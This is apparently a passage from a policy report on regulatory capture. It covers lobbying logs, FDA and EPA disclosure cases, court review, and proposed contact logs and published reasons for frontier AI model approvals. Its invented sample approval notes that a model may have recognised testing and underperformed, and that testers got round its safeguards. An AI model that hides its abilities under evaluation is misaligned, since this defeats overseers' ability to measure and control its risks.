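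These are counts of attendances rather than meetings. A single SEC meeting with 27 companies in April 2011 counts as 27 contacts, and a joint visit by four unions accounts for four of the five contacts that unions and advocacy groups had with the agency. Counting each meeting once would change the percentages, but the unions still lacked the kind of access that Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, had when he met the SEC's chair with only two of her officials present.

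Krawiec also compared the logs with comment letters and found the industry more united than press reports had suggested. Hedge funds asked for a narrow rule, mostly because they worried about losing banks' investments in their own funds, even though they compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed limits on them. So officials could not rely on one part of the industry to argue against another.

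The logs show that the industry had far more access, but Krawiec leaves open whether it had more influence. In The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, a co-author of Occupy the SEC's comment letter wrote that the final version rejected many of the exemptions banks had wanted and was stronger than the draft in many key places. That counts against reading the 93 percent figure as proof of capture, but it isn't decisive. The agencies wrote the draft after the meetings in the logs, and nobody knows how strict it would have been without those meetings.

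Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, tried to measure what such meetings were worth. He collected 904 meeting logs that the Federal Reserve had published on Dodd-Frank and matched 770 of them to particular rules. He tracked companies' share prices in the minutes and hours after the Fed announced a rule, using exact announcement times for 52 proposals and 37 final rules. Companies that had met the Fed before a proposal gained tens of billions of dollars in excess returns when it came out. They also did better than their most similar competitors that had not met the Fed, though by a smaller margin. Companies that had sent comments did about as well after the final rules as similar companies that had not.

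The Fed's rule on debit card fees illustrates Libgober's explanation that staff have the most freedom early on. Staff chose a price cap at the start and surveyed 131 banks about their costs to set it. When the Fed's governors met to approve the proposal, one asked why it put them "in the price-setting business". After hearings in Congress and some 11,000 comments, the Fed raised the cap from 12 cents to about 21 cents per transaction but did not replace it with another approach. While the rule was in development, three staff members each attended more than half of the meetings with outsiders. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, attended one, and Janet Yellen, then a governor, attended none. A log of only the top officials' meetings would have missed almost all of these meetings.

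Share prices are better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but companies may ask for meetings because they already expect to gain. Libgober calls the idea that the meetings caused the gains plausible but speculative. Share prices also don't measure whether the public lost. For example, the Fed decided that its debit card rule did not apply to American Express and PayPal, which helped those companies and arguably competition too.

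*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined how rules change in the last weeks before they become final. OIRA reviewed 1,526 final rules between January 2005 and June 2011, and outside groups lobbied it on 126 of them. For 119 of those, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text an agency sent to OIRA with the text it later published. The median change was 11 percent. Each additional meeting with only industry groups was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change.

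Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect for meetings with only public interest groups, but their estimate for those meetings was larger, at about 5 points, and much less precise. The study therefore doesn't show that public interest groups achieve less per meeting, though they do attend fewer meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, found that 65 percent of participants in OIRA meetings represented regulated industries and 12 percent public interest groups. OIRA meets with anyone who asks, so this imbalance reflects who has the staff and knowledge to ask.

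The software measured how much of a rule changed, not who benefited. In one case, drug companies lobbied OIRA about a rule affecting asthma inhalers and left a document asking for a later deadline for a common asthma drug. The final rule delayed that deadline by a year. This looks like influence, though the delay could have been a sensible way to protect patients. Haeder and Yackee take no position on whether such influence is harmful, and they describe their main result as an association that may not be causal.

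OIRA's log had been public for more than 20 years by then, but few people seem to have used it. In *The Lobbying You Have Never Heard Of* (2015), the same researchers reported that a news search found only a handful of articles about lobbying at the office.

### Aduhelm without a log

The FDA publishes a calendar of its top officials' outside meetings, but not a running list of its reviewers' contacts with applicants. Its rules generally bar it from revealing that an application exists before it approves the product, unless the company has already disclosed it. This secrecy protects companies from competitors, but that justification was weak for Aduhelm because Biogen had announced in October 2019 that it planned to apply.

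Congressional staff had to reconstruct the contacts afterward by merging separate lists from the FDA and Biogen, which gave the total of at least 115. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees break this down into 45 working-group meetings that included Billy Dunn, the FDA official in charge, and Biogen's head of clinical development, seven working-group meetings without those two, and 66 other calls and email exchanges. These figures add up to 118, which is consistent with "at least 115" but leaves the difference unexplained. The FDA told the staff that the true total was unknown.

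Only scheduling emails showed that the 66 unrecorded calls and exchanges had taken place. An FDA guide told project managers to archive "substantive" calls with companies, but it didn't define the word.

If the FDA had published each contact within a week or two, the advisory panel that met in November 2020 would have known that the agency had spent a year analysing the data with the company. Attendance lists would have shown that the statisticians stopped coming to the meetings in about October 2019, and a reporter or a panel member could have asked why. In fact, the news site STAT reported on the early conversation between Dunn and Biogen's head of research on June 29, 2021, three weeks after the approval.

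A log that started when Biogen completed its application in July 2020 would have missed almost all of the 115 contacts. To include the May 2019 conversation in Philadelphia, the duty to log contacts would have had to cover any discussion of the drug's prospects, even at a scientific conference.

A log might not have changed the decision, since the panel voted against the drug without one and the FDA approved it anyway. It would have been more useful to Public Citizen, which had to base its December 2020 complaint on what it could infer from outside. Six months before the approval, the group could have used a list of meetings to demand the minutes of particular ones.

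### What the records miss

Even good log entries leave out a lot. Libgober reproduces one from August 5, 2010, when 11 Fed staff met four people from Visa and two from a law firm. According to the entry, Visa presented a study of banks' debit card costs and described how it had collected the data. The Fed attached the non-confidential part of Visa's handout. But the entry has no docket number and doesn't record what Visa wanted the Fed to do. In September the Fed's staff began their own survey of debit card costs. An outsider could not tell from the log whether Visa's presentation affected the survey's design.

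Some logs contain little except names. Beyond Plastics' *EPA Visitor Logs Reveal Parade of Plastics and Chemical Companies* (2026) lists 16 industry representatives who visited the EPA's headquarters in February 2026. In March the agency asked for comments on lifting Clean Air Act requirements for pyrolysis, which breaks down plastic waste with heat. The request was one paragraph in a notice about a different kind of incinerator. Beyond Plastics, which campaigns against plastic pollution, considered the timing suspicious but acknowledged not knowing what the visitors had discussed. With a one-line summary of each meeting, it could have confirmed or dropped the suspicion.

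If a duty to log contacts begins when an agency publishes a proposal, the agency can avoid it by never publishing one. In July 2025 the EPA gave plants that make coke, a fuel for steelmaking, until mid-2027 to start monitoring their emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. It did so through an "interim final rule", which an agency can issue without taking comments first. *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback* (Reilly, 2025) cites minutes in the docket showing that only EPA staff and industry representatives attended meetings about the rule. It also describes emails in which an EPA employee refused to show a trade association the draft but asked a coke company for specific examples that would support a delay. The EPA answered that regulators commonly discuss technical details with industry and make worse rules if they don't.

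The EPA's records in that case were unusually informative because they included the agency's requests as well as the companies'. But the EPA had already issued the rule by the time Reilly wrote about the records in August.

Lobbyists can also switch to unlogged channels. In 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials were meeting lobbyists at a nearby coffee shop, where their names would not appear in the visitor records. Other unlogged lobbying happens more openly. *Generative Influence*, a report for Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), describes a consulting firm run by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator. The firm represents data centre companies in the committees of PJM, which runs the electricity market for all or part of 13 states. This work affects federal policy but doesn't appear in lobbying filings.

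### Lobbying on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady searched the lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2025, up from 1,332 people in 2022. Since one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

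The total includes anyone who mentioned AI once in a year of work on other subjects. It also leaves people out, because a lobbyist who worked on data centres may have written only "energy infrastructure" on the form. About 90 percent of the people counted did mention AI by name, so the growth is real even if the total is uncertain. In *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), David Moore reports that 11 large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025.

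Individual filings are hard to use. *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post by cainhillier on lobbying disclosures, examines one from the end of 2024, when Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000. The firm named its three lobbyists and listed AI in the same entry as cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance. Readers can't tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI or which congressional staff the lobbyists spoke to. Searching for "safety" doesn't help much either, because companies use the word both for protecting children online and for preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions.

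The register is therefore weaker evidence than Krawiec's logs, which at least showed that a company had met a regulator. The register measures how much effort companies put into persuading the government, and very little of that effort may concern the approval of any one model. It may also omit the contacts that matter most for an approval, since a developer's engineers can spend weeks talking to government testers without anyone qualifying as a lobbyist.

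In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, Anthropic would have had to report only that it had lobbied the House or the Senate on AI legislation, without attaching the bill's text, in a filing due up to 20 days after the end of the quarter.

Critics focused on the bill's text. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. One provision would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Companies often draft bills for legislators, and a draft that Congress has not passed can't be a case of capture. But publication led the company to promise a change within days, and the draft became public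 only because someone leaked it.

### A log for model approvals

A log for frontier model approvals would need to record enough for an outsider to link a request to a decision. Most of the fields below are meant to fix a problem in one of the records described above.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The model's name and version, and the number of its review file |
| Contact | Date, length and channel, including email and messaging apps, and who asked for it |
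| Outside participants | Names, employers and paying clients; for a trade association, the members behind the request |
| Officials | Names and units, including any unit that is reviewing the model but did not take part |
| Requests | What the outsiders asked for, what officials asked them for, and the answers |
| Documents | Titles of everything exchanged, with successive drafts of any text the agency will publish |
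| Withheld material | Its general subject, the reason for withholding it and who may read it |

The duty to disclose contacts should start with the first conversation about a particular model's release, even if the developer is still training the model. It should cover all staff who work on the review, as the Fed's policy did. The agency should publish entries within days, while outsiders can still object to the decision.

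The agency and the developer should each keep a list of their contacts with each other. Congressional staff could reconstruct the Aduhelm contacts only because they had a list from each side. Routinely comparing the two lists would reveal missing entries before the decision and discourage officials from leaving the note-taking to the company, as the FDA did with its working group.

Testers and developers may exchange dozens of messages a day during a review, and logging each one separately would waste the testers' time. The FDA's internal review of Aduhelm suggested filing a short bulleted summary by email during periods of frequent contact. A daily summary would be enough for routine technical questions, but any request to change a test, a deadline or a condition of release should get its own entry.

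Contacts from the president's staff are the hardest to include. Under the *Costle* ruling, an agency can keep many of them out of its docket, and a president who wants a model released quickly has little reason to disclose them voluntarily. Congress could require the agency to log them, though a president might challenge the law as an intrusion on confidential advice. A requirement to record only the date of each call and the office that made it would be easier to defend.

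## Published reasons for a decision

An outsider can learn from a contact log that a company asked an agency to change a test, but needs the agency's statement of reasons to judge whether it had good reason to agree. US courts, relying mostly on two Supreme Court cases, require the agency to connect its evidence to its conclusion and to defend the decision later on the grounds it gave at the time.

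### What the courts require

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a utility holding company needed the SEC's approval to reorganise. While the plan was under review, the company's managers bought preferred shares, expecting to exchange them for shares in the new company. The SEC would approve the plan only if the managers gave up the gain from the exchange, citing old court decisions about the duties of people who manage other people's money. The Supreme Court held that those decisions didn't support the order. The SEC's lawyers offered other justifications, but the Court said it could judge the order only on the grounds the SEC had given when issuing it, and sent the case back.

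The SEC then reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience of reorganisations and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The managers gained nothing from their earlier victory, but the SEC had to put its real policy in writing, so the next company could hold the agency to it.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned whether an agency's conclusion followed from its evidence. In 1977 the US road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It cancelled the order in 1981, under a new president. Carmakers were planning to use automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and the agency reasoned that many drivers would detach them. The Court unanimously found this explanation inadequate because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. The ruling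 also bars agencies from ignoring an important part of the problem or giving an explanation that contradicts their own evidence.

Carmakers had fought the airbag requirement for years. State Farm, the insurer that sued to save it, paid for crash injuries. The case reached the Court partly because a rich company happened to share the public's interest.

Agencies often fail these tests. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, estimated in 1997 that when courts struck down regulations, nearly 40 percent of the time it was because the agency had not adequately explained or documented its reasoning. The duty to give reasons can also help reviewers inside the agency before anyone sues. A reviewer who thinks a decision is wrong can tell a superior that it won't survive in court, which is a stronger argument than personal disagreement.

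### Reviews of approved medicines

Drug regulators have the most developed practice of publishing reasons. Under a 2007 law, the FDA must publish its file on any drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approving it. The file includes reviews by the agency's doctors, statisticians and other specialists. A summary review must describe any disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them.

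The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes a European public assessment report on each medicine that the EU authorises through the agency. The report sets out the evidence, the balance of benefits and risks, and the views of any expert committee members who disagreed with the majority. EU law also requires the EMA to publish the reasons for refusals. If a company withdraws its application, the EMA publishes whatever assessment it had completed.

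Outsiders have used such documents to find out what companies left out of medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, Matthews and colleagues studied the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had to register trials with the FDA if they meant to use them to support an application, so the reviews covered trials that never reached a journal. The team found 74 trials with 12,564 patients, searched for an article on each trial, and compared the published result with the FDA's verdict.

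| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 percent. The FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51 percent. The 23 unpublished trials had enrolled 3,449 patients, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later commentary. Some published articles also reported only certain analyses, which made trials the FDA considered failures look like successes.

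The journals made the drugs look more powerful as well as more reliable. On average, the benefit over placebo was 32 percent larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data. The distortion varied widely between drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that replacing the published results with the FDA's cut the estimated effect by 10 percent for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41 percent for nefazodone.

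Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or journals had rejected them. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the team pooled the FDA's data, so the study didn't show that the FDA had been wrong to approve them. It did show that the applicants' publications had misled doctors, while the agency's reviewers had recorded the failures correctly. Readers could use the same files to judge the agency too, by checking how many failed trials it had accepted alongside the successful ones.

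The correction also came late. Some of these drugs had been on sale for about 20 years by 2008, and the evidence had been in the FDA's files the whole time.

Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley (2012), in *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, applied the method to antipsychotics and found a much smaller gap. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update under the 2008 paper's title, found that journals had reported failed trials of newer antidepressants more openly, though some bias remained. Public registration of trials had become standard in the meantime, so the FDA's published reviews were probably not the only cause of the improvement.

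The method worked only because the FDA knew about every relevant trial. If an agency sees only the tests an applicant chooses to submit, its statement of reasons will reflect that selection, even if officials write it honestly.

### Letters refusing approval

Until 2025 the public seldom saw why the FDA had refused a drug. The agency explains a refusal to the company in a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and often suggests how to fix them. Companies could then choose how much to tell investors. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases reflected only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, as Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

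In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters, but the agency didn't act. Industry objected that they contained confidential business information. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, later said the agency didn't publish them because blacking out the confidential parts would have taken too many people.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters. This was a modest step, because all of them concerned drugs that the FDA had later approved, and most were already in its approval files (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the FDA went further, releasing 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish future letters promptly. The law firm Hogan Lovells found that in about two dozen cases the letter was the first public sign that an application existed.

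Companies noticed the FDA's policy of publishing its refusal letters. In February 2026 the drug company Disc published the FDA's letter refusing its drug bitopertin when it announced the decision, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that investors who sue a company could compare its statements with the agency's letter.

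Critics quoted in BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* questioned whether informing investors is the FDA's job. Investors are useful readers of complete response letters (CRLs) because they have the money and motive to read them closely. But they want to know whether a company misled them, and they have much less reason to complain when the FDA approves a company's drug too easily.

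The letters are useful for detecting capture mainly because they allow comparison. With enough of them, a researcher could check whether the FDA forgives a large company for a weakness that it held against a small one. Readers can also judge a later approval more easily if they can see the agency's original objections and how the company answered them.

The FDA stopped posting letters in April 2026, after the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. The company asked for advance notice, so that companies could contest what the agency planned to release. It also claimed that the policy of posting letters broke with decades of practice "with no adequate explanation", as Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported. The company used essentially the argument from *State Farm* to stop an agency from publishing its reasons.

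On July 10, days after confirming the pause, the FDA posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech (2026) reported. Most concerned manufacturing problems, and the agency had redacted some so heavily that whole sections were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice. On October 2 the agency restated its commitment to disclosure in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But by November 12 it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

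The policy is unstable partly because its legal basis is contested. The lawyer Eva Temkin argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the *Administrative Procedure Act*, according to *Expert*, RAPS's June 2026 report from an industry conference. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, also reported that the FDA planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would "clarify and expand" its commissioner's discretion to release the letters. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the policy, asked Congress in April for explicit authority, but he has since left.

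The consumer group CSPI (2026) made 32 recommendations for greater openness at the FDA. It judged that clearer statutes would help with 16 of them but were not definitely required for any. The history of the refusal letters suggests that clearer statutes would be worthwhile. The EMA's duty to publish refusals is in legislation, so a change of leadership can't end it.

### Ninety rules and seven court cases

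Courts can enforce a duty to give reasons only if someone brings a case. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), Wagner examined how often the 90 air-toxics rules from her earlier study were challenged in court. Judges ruled on only seven of them, about 8 percent.

Environmental groups brought six of the seven cases and won five. Industry brought the seventh, about plants that make a plastic resin, and joined two of the groups' cases. In one of the groups' cases, a court struck down the rule because it was connected to a defective rule on hazardous waste. In the other five, the groups raised 23 objections and won on ten.

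Eight of those ten concerned the standard itself. The EPA had interpreted the Clean Air Act in ways it did not allow, such as by setting no limit for some pollutants. The groups could make these arguments because the EPA had published how it arrived at its limits. If it had announced only the limits, they would have been much harder to challenge.

Winning in court often changed little in practice. When Wagner wrote, the EPA had fixed only one of the five rules that courts had sent back, and that took ten years. In three cases the judges had struck down the whole standard, so no federal limit applied to those plants in the meantime, although states could impose their own. The groups' victories may have left the air less protected than before. The companies that won the resin case had operated without the federal standard since 2003.

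The EPA was working on its rules during at least some of the delay. It published a revised proposal for cement kilns five years after losing in court and received more than 1,700 comments. After three petitions against the resulting rule, it withdrew most of it, tried again, and received another 3,000 comments. But it also repeated mistakes. In 2007 it lost on five points over brick kilns, four of which earlier rulings had already settled.

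Wagner doubts that the small number of cases means the other 83 rules were fine. A lawyer for one of the environmental groups told her that they couldn't afford to challenge every rule they objected to, and chose cases by the likely health benefits, the value of the precedent and the ease of winning. The groups also hadn't commented on most of the rules, and so had usually lost the right to sue. One lawyer's account is weak evidence, but the unchallenged rules were similar to the challenged ones in how much industry had dominated the process and how far the EPA had weakened its proposals.

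Wagner also suggests that court review could make capture worse. Staff who want to finish a rule will make concessions to whoever seems most likely to sue, and for most of these rules only industry had taken part. Her study can't show how often this happened, because a concession that prevents a lawsuit leaves no court case to count.

### Who can challenge an approval

The imbalance is likely to be larger for approvals. The *Administrative Procedure Act* requires an agency that denies a written application to give at least a brief statement of its grounds, unless the grounds are obvious or the agency is confirming an earlier denial. The Act doesn't require a similar statement for approvals. Unless another law requires more, as the 2007 law does for new drugs, an agency may be able to approve an application without publishing an explanation.

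A refused applicant has usually lost money. It also has standing, the right to bring a case, which in US federal courts requires an actual or threatened concrete injury. The people a wrongful approval would harm may not know it until the harm occurs, and each may have too little at stake to act, as in Pierce's clean-air example.

Two recent Supreme Court cases illustrate the difference. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax the conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug, and sincere concern about its safety was not enough. It therefore never considered whether the FDA's reasons were sound. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the Court held that lost sales were enough for shops to join a challenge to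 the FDA's refusal to approve an e-cigarette they wanted to sell. That ruling depended on the wording of a tobacco statute, so the two cases are not direct opposites.

An official with a borderline application therefore knows that a judge may review a weak explanation for refusing it but probably won't review a weak explanation for approving it. The safest course for the official is to explain refusals carefully or to avoid refusing.

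There are good objections to this argument. Drug companies rarely sue over a refusal, because they can usually fix the problem and reapply, and they will have to deal with the same officials over their next drug. Officials also have a strong reason to fear bad approvals. If a drug kills people, the public can find out who approved it, but patients who die waiting for a good drug are harder to identify. Economists have long argued that this makes the FDA too cautious.

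But fear of blame works only when people can trace the harm to the product. A drug that does nothing may never cause a scandal. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack, investigators may never learn which model it was, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Fear of blame is weakest in such cases, so it matters more that no one can sue.

Standing is easier to establish when the approved project has a fixed location. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that people living within 50 miles of a proposed reactor have standing to contest its licence. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Memphis residents challenged the transportation secretary's approval of a motorway through their park. The secretary had not explained why no other route would do. The Supreme Court sent the case back, and the government never built the road through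 the park. A frontier model has no comparable group of nearby residents, because its effects could reach anyone.

The FDA publishes its reasons for approving a drug, but the public can rarely sue to challenge the approval. When the FDA refuses a drug, it explains why in a letter to the company, which can sue, but the public usually can't read the letter. A statute for AI models could close both gaps by requiring published reasons for every decision and letting an appointed public advocate, of the kind described earlier, appeal against approvals.

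### Boilerplate, late reasons and delay

An agency can give reasons that tell readers almost nothing. "The benefits outweigh the risks" would fit any drug it has ever approved. A reader can test for boilerplate by asking whether a paragraph would still make sense in a decision about a different product. The best protection is to require the agency to give figures beside the limits it used, because it can't do that with stock phrases. Polished writing doesn't show that the reasons have substance, since a language model can now write a fluent case for either outcome in seconds.

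Officials may also decide first and look for reasons afterward. *Chenery* stops an agency's lawyers from inventing new grounds in court, but it doesn't stop officials from inventing them before they announce the decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Court rejected the explanation as contrived.

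The judges could see this only because they had emails and testimony as well as the official reasons. If they had read only the secretary's memo, they might have accepted it. A contact log could supply similar evidence about an approval by showing when an argument first appeared and who suggested it.

Writing reasons after forming a view can be honest and useful. Many people reach a conclusion by judgement and then find that it doesn't hold up when they try to write it down. An agency can keep this benefit and still limit abuse by fixing its standard before the results arrive and having reviewers sign and date their opinions before the head of the agency decides. Under these rules, the FDA would have had to explain separately why it changed its standard for Aduhelm late in the process.

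The most common complaint about the duty is that it slows agencies down. Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for what happens when agencies that fear the courts spend years on analysis or avoid making rules at all. The cement kiln rule fits this pattern, but broader evidence is mixed. Wagner cites a study by William Jordan, which found that strict court review between 1985 and 1995 generally did not significantly impede agencies in pursuing their goals. She also cites work by Anne Joseph O'Connell that challenges claims of ossification.

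Both studies concern rules, and a few months' delay matters more to a developer whose model may be out of date within a year. But an approval doesn't have to involve the thousands of public comments that caused much of the trouble over cement kilns. The FDA can publish its reviews within 30 days because its specialists write them while they assess the drug. Redacting secrets takes longer, as Gottlieb found, though Life Science Leader suggests that AI could help. For an AI model, reviewers could avoid most of this problem by writing a separate public statement from the start and keeping dangerous details in a confidential annex.

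### A model statement of reasons

The model and all the figures in the example below are invented. The list of tests applies the lesson of the antidepressant trials by having the agency register every test before it starts, so that nobody can quietly drop a bad result. The section on dissent follows the FDA's summary reviews.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | On May 4 the agency approved Model A, version 2, for release through the developer's own servers. It did not approve release of the model's weights. |
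| Standard | A model must not substantially increase an attacker's ability to cause mass harm, compared with tools already available. The agency fixed the limits below on March 1, before testing began. |
| Tests | The agency registered three tests and completed all three. Its own staff ran two, and an outside laboratory ran the biology test. The developer also submitted 11 tests of its own, which the agency read but did not rely on. |
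| Biology result | Novices using the model completed 21 percent of the steps in a harmless substitute for weapons work. Novices using only a search engine completed 17 percent. The limit was a difference of 10 points. |
| Cyberattack result | The model broke into 4 of 40 test networks without human help. The limit was 5. |
| Safeguards result | Expert testers needed 31 hours to get round the model's safeguards. The minimum was 20. |
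| Uncertainties | With only 40 networks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3 and 24 percent. In 15 percent of runs it also showed signs of recognising the test, so it may have performed below its ability. |
| Staff dissent | Two of the eight reviewers would have refused release, because the cyberattack result is too uncertain to show that the model is within the limit. The director agrees about the uncertainty but believes that the first condition below reduces the risk enough for a short period. |
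| Conditions | Only customers whose identity the developer has checked may use the model for computer security work. The developer must report serious misuse within 72 hours and apply again before it releases a more capable version. |
| Review date | The agency will repeat the cyberattack test on 200 networks and publish a new decision by August 2. If it does not, the approval will lapse. |
| Confidential annex | The annex contains the test tasks, the methods used to get round the safeguards, and the full reviews by staff. The agency's inspector general may read all of it. |

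## When disclosure deters capture and when it does not

An official who leaves a bad test result out of a statement of reasons risks someone noticing. Publishing more of the record increases that risk, though sometimes by less than reformers expect. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models the basic problem of a regulator that can hide what it learns about a firm.

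### Paying for silence

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly whose costs Congress covers, and at first only the firm knows whether it is efficient. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one can keep the difference in costs. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the firm's real costs. It can show Congress the proof or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge proof. The firm therefore has a reason to buy the agency's silence only when the agency has proof that the firm is efficient.

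Firms rarely buy an official's silence with cash. Laffont and Tirole list other inducements, which are jobs after government service, friendships, campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. A benefit worth one dollar to the official costs the firm more than one dollar, partly because of the legal risk and partly because most people would rather have the money than an expensive dinner.

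To deter capture, Congress can pay the agency a premium for handing over proof, as large as the biggest benefit the firm could offer for hiding it. It can also reimburse more of the firm's actual costs, which leaves the firm less hidden profit to protect but also less reason to become efficient. In the model Congress does both and nobody ever pays a bribe, but the threat of capture still costs the public money through the premium and the firm's higher costs. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress itself wants what is best for society, which they admit is an oversimplification.

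In an approval, the hidden proof might be a failed test. Governments seldom pay civil servants a bonus for bad news, so suppose that only the fear of exposure holds the official back. Let G be the firm's gain from having the evidence hidden, and k the share of that gain that can reach the official as a benefit. Let p be the chance of exposure and L the official's loss if it happens. Hiding the evidence pays when

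kG > pL

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, k is 0.2 and L is 60. The firm can then offer the official a benefit worth kG, or 20. To deter capture, the expected loss from exposure, pL, must be more than 20, so p must be above one third.

Exposure requires that someone records the fact, a reader understands it and a person with power acts on it. The chance of exposure, p, is the chances of these three steps multiplied together, with each chance assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

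| Illustrative case | Recorded | Understood | Acted on | p | Expected loss (pL) | Enough to outweigh 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good record, few expert readers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 13.5 | No |
| Perfect record, few expert readers | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 15 | No |
| Good record, more expert readers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 21.6 | Yes |
| The same, after a redaction that halves understanding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 10.8 | No |

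In this example, perfecting an already good record doesn't deter the official, but finding better readers does. The redaction then undoes that gain and leaves the official safer than in the first row. This problem is acute for frontier models, because the details an agency has the best reason to withhold may be the ones a reader needs. And because the chances multiply, high chances at the other steps can't make up for a very low one. If there were only a 30 percent chance that anyone with power would act, p would stay below one third even with a complete record and excellent readers.

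The other quantities matter as much as p. If a ban on taking jobs with applicants halved k, the firm could offer only 10, and even the redacted record would deter the official. But the release of a leading AI model may be worth far more to its developer than 100 on this scale. If G were 1,000 and k stayed at 0.2, even certain exposure would not deter the official. The share k would probably fall as G rose, since an official can accept only so many favours without attracting attention, but the offer could still exceed any penalty a civil servant faces.

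How much an official risks depends on the kind of favour. An official who takes a bribe risks prison, whereas one who joins the applicant two years later may risk only a hostile article. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that economists often treat bribes and later jobs as substitutes, so a rule that exposes one may push firms towards the other. The prospect of a job may influence an official even without an offer. Laffont and Tirole quote a former assistant secretary of defense as observing that an officer might damage his chances of a second career by controlling contractors too firmly. The officer could work that out without talking to a contractor, so a contact log would not show it.

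Hiding evidence also helps a firm only if missing evidence works in its favour. In Laffont and Tirole's model it does, because an efficient firm makes more money when Congress does not know it is efficient. But if an applicant for approval must pass every test on a list that the agency registered in advance, a missing result is a reason to refuse. To help the applicant, an official would have to invent a pass, which is riskier than hiding a failure because someone can repeat the test.

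Cutting firms off from officials would reduce k, but Tai (2016), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, points out that a regulator nobody can influence may learn less, because firms spend money on producing information partly in the hope of influencing the regulator. Tai would rather start with a bias against industry and let firms argue against it. A 1984 hazardous waste law did this with "hammer" provisions, default policies that applied if the regulator missed a deadline for writing its own rule. Requiring approval before release has a similar effect, because the applicant can't release its product until it produces evidence.

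Tai also gives a reason not to treat all secrecy as a sign of capture. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* argues that an agency can sometimes get better information from a firm than elected leaders could. If lobbyists influence politicians more than they influence the agency, the agency may protect the public by withholding information from the politicians.

### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

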